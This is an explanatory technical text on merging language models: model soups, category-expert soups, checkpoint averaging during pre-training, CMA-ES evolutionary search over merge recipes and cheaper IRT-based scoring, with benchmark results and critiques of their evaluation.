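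Averaging two models can also fail when there is a barrier, a region of higher loss, between them. With a loss of (w² − 1)², training runs that end at w = 1 and w = −1 both have zero loss, but their average, w = 0, has a loss of 1. Song and Zheng cite evidence that two models joined by a low-loss line compute their answers in similar ways, and that models relying on fundamentally different features cannot be joined by such a line.

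Wortsman and colleagues recount earlier experiments by Frankle and colleagues that show how much averaging depends on shared training. Averaging two networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, with the same starting weights but a different order of data, gave a model no better than guessing, but averaging caused no drop in accuracy when the two had shared the first part of their training.

Fine-tuning from a common base usually meets that condition, but a high learning rate can move a model out of the shared basin. In the CLIP experiments, barriers appeared mainly between models trained with high learning rates. Those models also had low accuracy, so the greedy soup left them out. A uniform soup beat the best single model only when every model in it performed well.

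Researchers also attribute the gains to the flatness of the loss near the middle of a basin. Individual runs often stop towards the edge, where a small shift can raise the loss sharply, and their average falls nearer the middle. New data move the basin slightly, which harms a model less if it is near the middle. This explanation goes back at least to stochastic weight averaging, a 2018 method that averages checkpoints from a single run.

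To find out when a soup could replace an ensemble, Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximation for two models:

soup loss − ensemble loss ≈ ½ α(1 − α) × (disagreement − curvature)

Here α is the share of the second model. Curvature measures how sharply the soup's loss bends upwards along the line between the models, so a basin favours the soup. Disagreement measures how much the two models' outputs differ, weighted by the soup's uncertainty, and always favours the ensemble. It is small if the models are alike or the soup is confident. The approximation closely tracked the measured differences once the researchers excluded the highest learning rate. Ensembling also made stated confidence a better guide to accuracy, which souping did not.

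### Soup Of Category Experts

The greedy soup method selects models by one overall score, which can hide the strength of a model that is weak in general but excellent at one part of the benchmark. In *Souper-Model*, Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues (2026) use the scores for individual parts to choose which models to average. They call the method Soup Of Category Experts (SoCE) and tested it mainly on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which measures whether a language model can call software functions correctly. The benchmark's problems fall into categories such as conversations with several turns and requests collected from real users.

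SoCE has four steps:

1. For every pair of categories, calculate the correlation between models' scores. A correlation near 1 means that models good at one category are usually good at the other, and a correlation near 0 means that success in one says little about the other.
2. Keep the categories that correlate weakly, below a chosen threshold, with at least one other category.
3. For each of these, pick the model with the highest score as the expert.
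4. Average the experts with every combination of weights from 0.1 to 0.9, in steps of 0.1, that adds up to 1. Also try equal weights. Keep the combination with the highest average score over all categories.

Scores in the leaderboard's multi-turn categories correlated with one another at 0.96 to 0.98, so one expert could cover all of them. Scores in the basic multi-turn category correlated at only 0.07 with scores on requests from real users, which suggests that a second expert could add something. With three experts and weights in steps of 0.1, there are 36 combinations, and the search has to build and score a model for each.

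Maiti and colleagues applied the method to public function-calling models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. They also tested it on MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages, and on three categories of ∞Bench, which tests models on long documents. All scores in the table are percentages.

| | Function calling, 70B | Function calling, 8B | MGSM | ∞Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
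| Best single model | 78.45 | 72.37 | 50.9 | 27.44 |
| Uniform soup of all candidates | 68.33 | 69.80 | 47.0 | 27.44 |
| Uniform soup of the experts | 78.40 | 74.01 | 47.8 | 27.85 |
| Experts with searched weights | 80.68 | 76.50 | 51.7 | 28.0 |

The best 70B soup gave a weight of 0.5 to xLAM-2-70b, the strongest parent, 0.3 to watt-tool-70B and 0.2 to CoALM-70B. CoALM-70B scored only 54.49 on the whole benchmark, so choosing models by overall score would probably have excluded it. The soup solved about 97% of the problems that each parent could solve, and 32 of the 380 that none of the parents could solve.

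Maiti and colleagues intended to choose models and weights on a validation set and report results on a separate test set, but none of the benchmarks came with such a split, so they used the leaderboard scores for both, a limitation they acknowledge. This matters most for the search over weights, which kept the best of many soups on the same problems used for the final score. For the 70B models, the uniform soup of the experts was no better than the best parent, so the entire gain of 2.2 points came from the search. The search also accounted for the whole gain of 0.8 points on MGSM.

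Luck is unlikely to explain all of the 4.1-point gain with the 8B models, where equal weights already gave 1.6 points. It could more easily explain the gains of under one point on MGSM and ∞Bench. A comparison that involved no choice of experts is better evidence that averaging itself helps. On the function-calling benchmark, the mean score was 49.85% for about 500 ordinary checkpoints and 52.75% for about 100 random soups.

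To check for overfitting, Maiti and colleagues ran the finished soups on three unrelated tests of common sense, instruction following and reasoning. No soup scored more than 1.08 points below its best parent, and they concluded that there was no significant regression. But the same paper reports larger drops on other tests. On LongBench, a test of long documents, the 8B soup scored 24.7 and its parent ToolACE-2-8B scored 30.9. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the soup scored 64.0 and ToolACE scored 67.8. The soup outscored xLAM-2-8b, which supplied 70% of its weights, on both tests, and it outscored all three parents on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. A developer who replaced ToolACE with the soup would still get a model that handles long documents less well, and would not see this from the function-calling score.

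TIES and DARE did far worse in these experiments. With the 8B models, they scored about 44% on function calling, solved none of the multi-turn problems, and fell below 10% on MMLU-Pro. The parent models had changed 53% of the active weights in conflicting directions, and the figure was 82% for the weights with the largest changes, so TIES discarded many large changes. But the comparison favours SoCE, because its averaging weights came from a search on the benchmark, and the paper gives results for only one density setting each for TIES and DARE at each model size.

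Maiti and colleagues advise developers to disclose how they made a soup, test it for safety and bias, and avoid mixing safety-trained models with uncensored ones. None of the benchmarks in their experiments measures refusals.

### Averaging checkpoints during pre-training

Pre-training is the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. Developers measure its length in tokens, the word fragments that the model reads. They save checkpoints along the way, and averaging a few recent ones takes almost no computation. These checkpoints share all their training up to the earliest one, so their weights are usually close together.

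*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, tested checkpoint averaging on models with up to 200 billion parameters. Many were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. In one with 100 billion parameters, averaging raised the score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 54.3 to 61.6. The best spacing between checkpoints grew with model size, from about 4 billion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model to about 80 billion tokens for the 100-billion-parameter one. By the end of training, averaging 15 checkpoints scored nearly one point higher than averaging three. Early in training, more checkpoints or wider spacing could lower the score, because the average included weights that were still changing fast.

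The Seed team also found that averages from a run with a constant learning rate could match a model whose learning rate had gone through the usual final reduction. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, showed why with simple algebra. Let θ₀ be the first of four checkpoints, and let g₁, g₂ and g₃ be the updates that lead from each to the next, so that θ₁ = θ₀ − g₁, θ₂ = θ₁ − g₂ and θ₃ = θ₂ − g₃. Then

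(θ₀ + θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)/4 = θ₀ − ¾g₁ − ½g₂ − ¼g₃

The average contains three quarters of the first update, half of the second and a quarter of the third, much as if the learning rate had fallen linearly. A developer can approximate other schedules by choosing other weights. To scale the three updates by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the developer gives θ₃ a weight of 0.2, θ₂ a weight of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, θ₁ a weight of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and θ₀ the remaining 0.1. The match is only approximate because smaller early steps during training would have given the model different parameters, which would have changed its later updates.

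Averaging checkpoints can help population-based training avoid cutting the learning rate too early. A developer can score an averaged copy of the model, which gets much of the benefit of a cut, while the main run continues at its high learning rate.

Tian and colleagues, most of them at Ant Group, compared lowering the learning rate with averaging checkpoints on Ling-mini, a model with 16.3 billion parameters. After 10.2 trillion tokens they split the run in two and trained each branch for another 400 billion. One branch lowered its learning rate as usual and scored an average of 62.67 across the benchmarks. The other kept the rate constant, and the model made by averaging its checkpoints scored 63.95. How much training the checkpoints spanned mattered more than their number or spacing. Each score comes from the checkpoint or merge with the highest benchmark average, so selection on the reported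 tests may have raised both scores a little.

#### Searching for the weights

*Checkpoint Merging via Bayesian Optimization in LLM Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) searched for the best weight to give each checkpoint instead of fixing the weights in advance. The team first tried all 55 pairs of 11 checkpoints from Baichuan2, an open Chinese and English model. Neighbouring checkpoints usually combined well. But a merge of the checkpoints at 220 billion and 2.2 trillion training tokens scored only 25.26% on a Chinese knowledge test, close to the 23.89% of the earlier checkpoint alone.

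For each neighbouring pair, they then looked for the best share λ to give the later checkpoint. Their program worked as follows:

1. It scored merges at a few values of λ on held-out data.
2. It fitted a curve to those scores, with an estimate of its own uncertainty at every point.
3. It used the curve to choose the next λ, for instance the one with the highest expected improvement, E[max(f(λ) − f*, 0)], where f(λ) is the unknown score at λ and f* the best score so far.
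4. It built and scored that merge, added the result to the data, and returned to step 2.

This procedure, Bayesian optimisation, suits scores that take a lot of computation because it chooses each trial carefully. Across four pairs of checkpoints, the weights it found beat equal weights by between 0.6 and 1.8 points on the average of four benchmarks. For one pair, equal weights scored 46.37, below the better checkpoint's 47.15, and the weights found by the search scored 48.13.

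More recent work gives less reason to search for the best weights. The Seed team found that three weighting formulas gave nearly the same results late in training. *Extra-Merge* (2026) reports that equal weights gave a lower and steadier loss on GPT-2 Small than weights favouring recent checkpoints. The spacing between checkpoints may explain the difference from earlier results. Liu and colleagues merged checkpoints about 200 billion tokens apart, where one could be clearly better than its neighbour. In one such pair, only 13% of the weightings they tried improved on the better checkpoint, compared with 76% for a later pair of nearly equal quality.

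*Trajectory Soup* (2026) combines the two kinds of averaging. It first averages selected checkpoints within each of several separately trained branches, then averages the resulting models.

### Averaging in released models

Developers have used these methods in released models. The base version of A.X K2, a mixture-of-experts model, is an average of the last six pre-training checkpoints. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), these were about 1.6 billion tokens apart, and a preset formula gave more weight to the later ones. The developers report that such merges consistently beat each individual checkpoint in the window. Because the formula fixed the averaging weights, this final step involved much less selection than a search for the best weights would.

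The technical reports for Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 also mention merging during pre-training, but the Seed team noted that neither gave details of the method.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports little gain from averaging. The developers made 22 merged checkpoints, some with equal weights and others blending two checkpoints in proportions such as 0.2 to 0.8. They compared these with the checkpoint they had already selected, on the same benchmarks they had used to select it. They found a trade-off and did not treat merging as a decisive source of extra capability.

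The Canadian company Cohere merged at a later stage to make Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model for business use. It trained separate experts for different domains from a shared instruction-tuned model, then averaged their weights. *Command A* (2025) describes the search for the proportions as partly manual and partly brute force. The developers gave more weight to experts in domains where a merge was doing badly, and also tried small changes around the current best proportions. Maiti and colleagues report seven experts and about 500 evaluation measures. SLERP and task vectors did not significantly improve on the plain weighted average.

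Command A's developers found that giving an expert more weight usually improved performance in its own domain, as expected, but the losses in other domains were much harder to predict. With 500 measures, they could still detect many of those losses, which a search on a single benchmark would miss.

The stage of training also affects what a merge can damage. Safety training normally follows pre-training, so when the developers of A.X K2 averaged pre-training checkpoints, the model had not yet learned refusals that averaging could weaken. Experts made from an instruction-tuned model may already have safety training. If they do, the proportions in which they are merged, chosen for their skills, also determine how much of each expert's safety training goes into the merge.

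## Evolutionary search over merge recipes

Cohere chose the proportions for Command A partly by hand, and Maiti and colleagues tried every combination of a few weights. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical as the number of settings grows. A recipe with three parents and two settings for each has six numbers to choose, and testing nine values of each would mean building and scoring 9⁶ = 531,441 merges. An evolutionary search needs far fewer because it uses the scores of earlier merges to choose the next ones.

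Akiba and colleagues, at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, described a search of this kind in a March 2024 preprint and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. The search uses the CMA-ES algorithm. Song and Zheng use the method as their survey's example of search-based merging, and developers have since added it to two open-source packages, MergeKit and Optuna Hub.

### How CMA-ES works

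The name stands for "covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy". Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, presents it as a method for black-box problems, where a program can score any candidate but has no formula or gradient for the score. A candidate is a list of numbers, such as the settings of one merge. The program draws candidates from a normal distribution, which resembles a cloud of points that is densest in the middle. It keeps track of three things:

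- the mean m, which is the centre of the cloud;
- the step size σ, which sets its overall width;
- the covariance matrix C, which sets its shape, including which numbers vary most and which tend to rise or fall together.

Each generation has five steps:

1. Draw a population of candidates, each of the form x = m + σy, where y comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance C.
2. Score the candidates and rank them from best to worst.
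3. Move the mean to a weighted average of the better half: m ← w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where x₁ is the best candidate and has the largest weight.
4. Reshape the cloud so that it stretches in the directions that led to good candidates: C ← (1 − a − b)C + a·ppᵀ + b·(w₁y₁y₁ᵀ + w₂y₂y₂ᵀ + …). Here a and b are small learning rates, and p is a running total of the mean's recent moves, in which older moves gradually fade.
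5. Change the step size. If the recent moves of the mean mostly point the same way, increase σ. If they mostly cancel, reduce it.

The product yyᵀ in step 4 is a table with an entry for every pair of numbers in the candidate. An entry is positive if its two numbers moved in the same direction and negative if they moved in opposite directions. Adding the table to C makes similar moves more likely in the next generation. Hansen's current default version also makes moves like those of the worst candidates less likely.

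For step 5, the program compares the length of the running total with the length it would have on average if selection were random. The step size is then multiplied by

exp[r × (actual length / expected length − 1)]

where r depends on the number of settings and the population size. In a search with six settings and nine candidates per generation, Hansen's defaults make r about 0.26, so a total twice as long as expected widens the cloud by about 30%.

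Suppose a search has two settings, the weights of a Japanese parent model and a maths parent model, and both start at 0.5. The default population size for two settings is six. The scores below are invented.

| Rank | Japanese weight | Maths weight | Score | Share in the new mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 34 | 0.637 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 31 | 0.285 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 24 | 0.078 |
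| 4 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 22 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 19 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 8 | 0 |

The new Japanese weight is 0.637 × 0.60 + 0.285 × 0.70 + 0.078 × 0.40 = 0.61, and the new maths weight is 0.68. The two best candidates had both weights above 0.5, so the cloud also tilts, making the next candidates more likely to have two high weights or two low ones.

The shares depend only on rank. If the best candidate had scored 90 instead of 34, the new mean would be the same. A merge therefore gets the same share whether it beats the next-ranked merge by one question or by 300, and chance can easily decide the order of two merges with similar scores.

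CMA-ES can also settle on a local optimum, a recipe that scores higher than similar recipes but lower than some less similar one. Larger populations reduce this risk but slow the search. Hansen adds that the rule for the step size works less well when scores are very noisy. DARE can introduce such noise because it discards changes at random, so two merges with the same settings may score differently.

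### Searching over weights and densities

Akiba and colleagues wanted a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese. Sakana AI's *Evolutionary Model Merge* (2024), the company's own account of the project, reports that the team had first tried to merge Japanese and maths models by hand and failed to find a good recipe. For the search they used three parents, all with 7 billion parameters and all fine-tuned from the same base model, Mistral-7B-v0.1:

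- Shisa Gamma 7B v1, a general Japanese model;
- WizardMath 7B v1.1, an English maths model;
- Abel 7B 002, another English maths model.

They merged the parents with a combination of DARE and TIES and used CMA-ES to choose a weight and a density for each parent. The weight determined how much the parent's changes counted, and the density was the share of those changes that DARE kept.

Three parents with two numbers each give six settings. The standard population size for n settings is 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. For six settings this is 4 + 5, so each generation had nine candidates. Under Hansen's formula for the shares, the best candidate contributes 49% of the new mean, the next three contribute 28%, 16% and 7%, and the other five contribute nothing.

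Every setting started at 0.5 with a step size of 1/6, so three steps in either direction covered the range from 0 to 1. The search then went as follows:

1. CMA-ES proposed nine sets of six numbers.
2. The program built a merged model from each set.
3. Each model answered 1,069 Japanese maths questions, and its fitness was the share it got right.
4. CMA-ES updated its distribution and proposed nine more sets.
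5. After 1,000 trials, or about 111 generations, the researchers kept the model with the highest fitness.

The 1,000 candidates gave 1,069 answers each, or 1,069,000 in total. Scoring is most of the work in such a search, and these answers produced only 1,000 scores to guide the choice of six settings.

The winning recipe gave the three parents similar weights that added up to nearly 2, so the merge went further from the base model than an average would. The Japanese parent had by far the highest density, meaning that the recipe found by CMA-ES discarded less of it than of the others. Akiba and colleagues suggest this is because DARE works badly on models that have changed a lot, and the Japanese parent was built on a model that had trained on another 100 billion tokens of Japanese text.

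The researchers also tried separate settings for different groups of layers, but saw no notable improvement, which they attributed to the small amount of data. In *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025), also from Sakana AI, Abrantes, Lange and Tang argue that fixed groups limit which merges a search can find, so they let the group boundaries move.

### The problem with the fitness questions

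The final test was the Japanese part of MGSM, which has 250 questions translated from GSM8K, a collection of English school maths problems. The search needed a separate set of questions.

Akiba and colleagues tried translating GSM8K's large training set into Japanese, but this did not work well. Open maths models had already trained on those questions, so their scores did not accurately measure their ability. A parent model that had memorised an answer in English might still be able to use it when the question was in Japanese. A search using these scores would probably favour recipes that preserved memorised answers, whether or not they improved the model's maths.

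Instead, they took the fitness data from the GSM8K test set. MGSM uses the first 250 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, so the team translated the other 1,069 and used those. This kept the final test separate from the search, but the team had now used 81% of the English test set for selection, so a later score for the merged model on the full GSM8K test would not be independent.

The fix also depends on the parent models not having seen the test questions in training. Outsiders can't check this for WizardMath and Abel because their training data are not public. Anyone who merges downloaded models has the same problem, since a parent may have been trained on a benchmark even if the search didn't use it.

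Selecting models on a popular leaderboard also risks overfitting to its tests. Automerger, an experiment by Maxime Labonne, picks two random models from the top 20 of the Open LLM Leaderboard and merges them by SLERP or DARE-TIES. Some of the merged models do well enough to join the leaderboard, where they can be picked for further merges. Akiba and colleagues predicted that these models would overfit the leaderboard's tests, but they did not measure it. Labonne had said that his aim was mainly to collect data about merging.

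### Searching over the path through the layers

A language model processes each token in a series of layers, each passing its output to the next. The second part of the method leaves the weights inside each layer unchanged and searches for a new route through the layers of two models. Akiba and colleagues call this merging in data flow space, to distinguish it from merging in parameter space, which blends the weights.

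Hobbyists already stacked layers from different models by hand, a practice called frankenmerging. Doing it systematically is hard because there are so many possible routes through the layers. With two 32-layer models, each step can use any of 64 layers or be skipped, so there are 65⁶⁰ possible routes of 60 steps, a 109-digit number.

The researchers reduced the choices by fixing the order of the layers. They listed all the layers of model A followed by all the layers of model B, repeated that list three times, and searched only over which of the 192 entries to include. Early experiments had suggested that most of the arrangements this excluded would work badly. The search space still contained 2¹⁹² possible routes, about 6 × 10⁵⁷.

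For a small example, take two models with three layers each and repeat the list twice:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include? | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

A token would pass through A1, A2, B2 and A3 in that order. CMA-ES works with continuous numbers, so it assigned a number to each entry, and the program included a layer if its number was above zero.

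In this route, B2 receives the output of A2, although it was trained to receive the output of B1. To reduce the mismatch, the search also evolved a scaling factor for each possible jump between layers, which multiplies the signal before the next layer receives it. With 64 layers there are up to 64 × 64 = 4,096 factors, far more than the six settings of the parameter-space search. Setting all the factors to 1 in a finished model lowered its performance by more than 20 percent.

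Two further measures helped the search avoid models that wrote nonsense. The route had to begin with model A's first layer and end with its last, and the merge used A's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). At the start, the search was likely to include all of A's layers on the first pass, so early candidates behaved much like A.

The search ran for 100 generations of 128 candidates, or 12,800 routes. It scored them on batches of 200 questions and used another 200 to decide which version to keep. At one batch per candidate, scoring required 2.56 million answers. The chosen routes were longer than those of the parents, so the resulting models had about 10 billion parameters and took more computation to run.

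A developer can combine the two kinds of merging by first blending the three parents' weights, then using the result as one of the two models in the search over routes. The best pairing was the blended model and the Japanese parent. The route for this pair went through nearly all the blended model's layers first, then alternated between the two models' layers.

### Results on Japanese maths

An answer counted as correct only if its last number was right and its reasoning was in Japanese. The table gives the percentage of the 250 test questions each model answered correctly and its average score on nine Japanese language tasks that the search did not use.

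| | Japanese maths | Nine-task average |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (Japanese parent) | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath (maths parent) | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel (maths parent) | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Evolved weights and densities | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Evolved route only | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Evolved weights, then route | 55.2 | 66.2 |
| TIES, not optimised | 4.4 | 63.7 |
| DARE and TIES, not optimised | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Frankenmerge, not optimised | 0.0 | 16.1 |
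| Best fine-tuning result on maths | 43.2 | 55.9 |

The same merging method scored 35.2% with standard settings and 52.0% with evolved ones, a difference of 42 questions out of 250. A score near 50% on a test of that size has a standard error of about three points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But the standard settings came from a popular tutorial and had not been tuned for these parent models. The baselines also did not include a random search of the same size, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of CMA-ES from the benefit of trying 1,000 recipes.

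The evidence that adding a route helped is weaker. The difference between 52.0% and 55.2% is only eight questions. The researchers also tried every pairing of models for the route search and reported the best scores, which may have raised the 55.2% figure slightly.

The parents were better at maths than their scores suggest, because the test required them to reason in Japanese. WizardMath scored 83.2% on GSM8K in English. Akiba and colleagues examined a larger merge made by evolving the route and found that it often improved on the maths parent, either by writing in Japanese where the parent had reasoned correctly but in English, or by avoiding the parent's misreadings of the Japanese question and mistakes in reasoning. Part of the gain therefore came from combining maths skill with the right language, as the researchers wanted.

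The 7-billion-parameter merge also answered some questions that none of its parents could. One asked for the sum of the months and days of two successive Setsubun festivals, given the dates of the first day of spring. The question requires knowing that Setsubun falls on the day before, as well as doing the addition. The merge gave the correct answer, 9. Shisa Gamma and WizardMath both failed, and WizardMath also failed when given the question in English. On another question, about the inner volume of three boxes with thick walls, the merge answered 351 cubic inches, when the correct answer was 72. WizardMath solved this one in English, so the merge had not carried over all of its parent's ability to Japanese.

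For the fine-tuning comparison, Akiba and colleagues trained each parent on the same 1,069 questions for three passes, using two kinds of fine-tuning and three learning rates. The best maths score, 43.2%, came from training a small set of weights added to WizardMath, which also lowered its average on the nine language tasks from 60.1 to 55.9. Updating all the weights did more damage, lowering Abel's average from 56.5 to 37.5. The evolved merge, using the same data, scored higher on maths and kept more of its other abilities than the fine-tuned models did.

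But fine-tuning used 3,207 training examples (three passes through 1,069 questions), while the search generated more than a million answers. Fine-tuning on all the data behind the three parents might have been a stronger baseline, but much of that data was not public. The Japanese training alone had probably taken more than 10,000 hours of GPU time, and the merge benefited from it without repeating it.

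### Results on other tasks

The fitness function measured only maths in Japanese, but the average score on the nine language tasks rose from 66.1 for the best parent to 70.5. The change was uneven across individual tasks.

| Task | Japanese parent | Evolved weights | Evolved weights, then route |
|---|---|---|---|
| JComQA (common sense) | 91.2 | 89.1 | 88.2 |
| JNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 72.1 | 65.7 | 50.3 |
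| MARC (product reviews) | 94.6 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| JSQuAD (reading comprehension) | 73.9 | 89.5 | 78.6 |
| JAQKET (quiz questions) | 68.0 | 77.7 | 77.8 |
| XLSum (summarising) | 25.9 | 25.5 | 23.2 |
| XWino (resolving pronouns) | 80.5 | 81.2 | 73.0 |
| MGSM (maths) | 29.6 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| JCoLA (grammar) | 58.7 | 60.5 | 73.0 |
| **Average** | **66.1** | **70.5** | **66.2** |

The suite has its own maths task, so the average is not entirely independent of what the search optimised. The score on that task rose by 20.4 points, which accounts for about half of the average's gain. The average over the other eight tasks rose from 70.6 to 73.1.

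Two of the changes are consistent with the parents' scores. On JNLI the maths models scored 42.7 and 51.8, and the merge scored 65.7, down from the Japanese parent's 72.1. On JSQuAD the maths models scored 84.6 and 83.8, both above the Japanese parent, and the merge scored 89.5. The gain on JAQKET is harder to explain this way because no parent scored above 69.0. The search had no information about any of these tasks, so it could not have selected for the gains or against the loss on JNLI.

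Adding the route raised the score on the researchers' own maths test by 3.2 points but lowered the suite average by 4.3, to practically the same level as the Japanese parent's. JNLI dropped to 50.3, almost 22 points below that parent's score. Even the suite's maths score fell, from 50.0 to 40.0. The suite's maths test uses different prompts and marking rules from those in the search, so the route may have helped only with the question format used in the fitness function.

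To make a model that answers questions about images, the team also merged Shisa Gamma with the language part of LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B. They left the part that processes the image unchanged. They measured fitness on questions from the Japanese Visual Genome collection. The scores below measure how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer, and answers in the wrong language usually scored zero.

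| | Other questions from the same collection | New questions about Japanese scenes |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA parent | 14.3 | 41.1 |
| Evolved weights | 19.7 | 51.2 |
| Evolved weights, then route | 20.4 | 47.6 |

Here too, adding a route slightly improved the result on questions like those in the fitness function but made it worse on a different test. The test of Japanese scenes had only 50 questions, so this comparison would be weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the results for the maths model.

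### Larger models and irrelevant parents

Akiba and colleagues also tested the method on two larger models, each with 13 billion parameters, from the Llama 2 family. ELYZA, the Japanese parent, scored 13.2% on the maths test, and MetaMath, the English maths parent, scored 8.0%. Blending them with evolved weights and densities produced a model that scored 31.2%, and adding a route raised the score to 34.0%. Without the scaling factors, the version with a route scored 26.4%, lower than the blended model alone.

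The 13-billion-parameter merges did worse than the 7-billion-parameter ones, which the researchers attribute to weaker parents. Results from evolving only the route depended heavily on which parent came first. One order scored 23.2% and the other 12.8%, though the paper is inconsistent about which was which. In the better merge, the search had left out layer 30 of MetaMath, which was harmful for this task. Removing only that layer from the original MetaMath model raised its score from 8.0% to 10%.

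At this size, the merge with evolved weights more than doubled the maths score but did not improve the average on the language suite. It averaged 59.7, slightly below ELYZA's 60.2, and without the suite's maths task the average fell from 65.4 to 64.1. JNLI fell by 8.5 points and XWino by 12.0, while reading comprehension and quiz scores rose by between four and five points.

Another experiment tested whether the choice of parents mattered. Akiba and colleagues had picked the original three by hand for their skill in Japanese or maths. They then added up to eight models unrelated to either, including German, Spanish, Korean and Arabic models and one for biomedicine. All were based on versions of Mistral 7B. They also normalised the weights, which they had not done in the main experiment, because there could be as many as 11 parents.

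| Irrelevant parents added | Japanese maths | Nine-task average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| 1 | 46.8 | 64.2 |
| 2 | 46.8 | 64.1 |
| 4 | 48.4 | 64.0 |
| 8 | 40.8 | 65.8 |

The search still worked fairly well with up to four irrelevant parents. With eight, its result still beat all the original parents, but the score fell by 9.2 points. Some of this drop may have come from running too few generations. Eleven parents have 22 settings, for which the standard population is 13, so 1,000 trials would allow only about 77 generations, compared with 111 for the original three parents.

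The merge in the row with no irrelevant parents used the same three models as the main experiment and differed only in normalising the weights. The maths score fell from 52.0 to 50.0, a difference of five questions, but the nine-task average fell from 70.5 to 65.9. A developer who selected only on maths could therefore have ended up with either recipe, despite a gap of almost five points on abilities the maths test did not measure.

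### What a merge inherits

Akiba and colleagues write that their merged models inherit the parents' limitations as well as their skills, and that some answers lacked logical coherence. Licence restrictions can also carry over, and because WizardMath's licence allowed only non-commercial research, Sakana AI released the main merge under similar terms. The team then repeated the search with Arithmo2, a freely licensed maths model, in place of WizardMath. The new merge scored 52.4% on the maths test and 69.0 on the language suite, which suggests that the original result did not depend on WizardMath in particular.

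The researchers also say their study did not cover instruction fine-tuning or alignment, and warn that the models might give factually wrong answers. They describe the models as mainly a proof of concept that would need further checks before wide public use. None of their tests measured refusals, so the results do not show whether the search strengthened or weakened them. Later researchers added a safety term to the fitness function.

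## Cheaper scoring, several objectives and diverse populations

Sakana AI's search for a Japanese maths model generated more than a million answers to choose six settings. Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025), in *MERGE³*, estimate that this search would take 62 days on a single consumer graphics card, the only hardware that many people who merge models have. The search also combined each candidate's results into one score, and its algorithm, CMA-ES, drew all candidates from a single probability distribution. Later methods changed each of these parts of the search.

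### Scoring a merge on a few questions

In MERGE³, each merge answers a small random subset of the questions, sometimes only 20, and a statistical model predicts how it would do on the rest. The prediction uses item response theory, which test designers developed for exams such as the SAT. The theory describes each test-taker by a list of abilities, and each question by its difficulty and the abilities it calls for. The probability that model m answers question i correctly is

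P = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ·γₘ + βᵢ))

Here γₘ lists the model's abilities, αᵢ lists how much the question depends on each ability, and βᵢ is the question's difficulty. The product αᵢ·γₘ multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. MERGE³ uses 15 abilities, which have no names because the fitting program infers them only from patterns of right and wrong answers.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Estimate α and β for every question from the public results of other models on the Open LLM Leaderboard.
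2. Have each parent answer all the questions once, and estimate its abilities γ from the results.
3. Build a candidate merge and have it answer the small subset.
4. Assume that the merge's abilities are a linear combination of its parents' abilities, γ = λ₁γ₁ + λ₂γ₂ for two parents, and find the λ values that best fit its answers.
5. Use these abilities to predict its answers to the remaining questions.

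The estimated score is then

(correct answers in the subset + sum of the predicted probabilities for the other questions) / total number of questions

Suppose a merged model gets 9 of 20 questions right, and its average predicted probability of a correct answer on another 980 is 0.41. Its estimated score is (9 + 401.8)/1,000, or 41.1%, while the 20 questions alone would give 45%. A second version of the estimator takes a weighted average of these two figures.

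The linear assumption saves data because the program estimates only one λ per parent from the 20 answers, instead of 15 abilities. Mencattini and colleagues found that, on five benchmarks, their estimates had smaller errors than the raw subset score or two general-purpose estimators from item response theory. Choosing the subset at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods of picking representative questions.

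They then merged Japanese and maths models and compared the results with Sakana AI's finished model. The times are estimates for one NVIDIA 4090 card.

| Search | Candidates | Questions per candidate | Time | Japanese maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI | 1,000 | about 1,000 | 62 days | 49% |
| MERGE³ | 175 | 100 | 21 hours | 42% |
| MERGE³ | 175 | 50 | 12 hours 20 minutes | 38% |
| MERGE³ | 175 | 30 | 10 hours 30 minutes | 38% |
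| MERGE³ | 175 | 20 | 10 hours 15 minutes | 34% |

The paper reports a 50-fold saving in computation, but part of this comes from trying fewer candidates, not from the estimator. The paper also claims to preserve quality, but the best MERGE³ model scored seven points below Sakana AI's. The comparison may slightly favour Sakana AI's model, because the questions used to select it and the test questions both came from the GSM8K test set.

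### What the linear assumption can miss

Suppose a question depends equally on maths and Japanese, so α = (1, 1), and has a difficulty of 3. A maths parent with abilities (2.5, 0.5) has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a Japanese parent with abilities (0.5, 1.5) has a 27% chance. If both λ values are 0.5, the merge has abilities (1.5, 1.0) and a predicted chance of 38%. If both are 0.8, it has abilities (2.4, 1.6) and a predicted chance of 73%.

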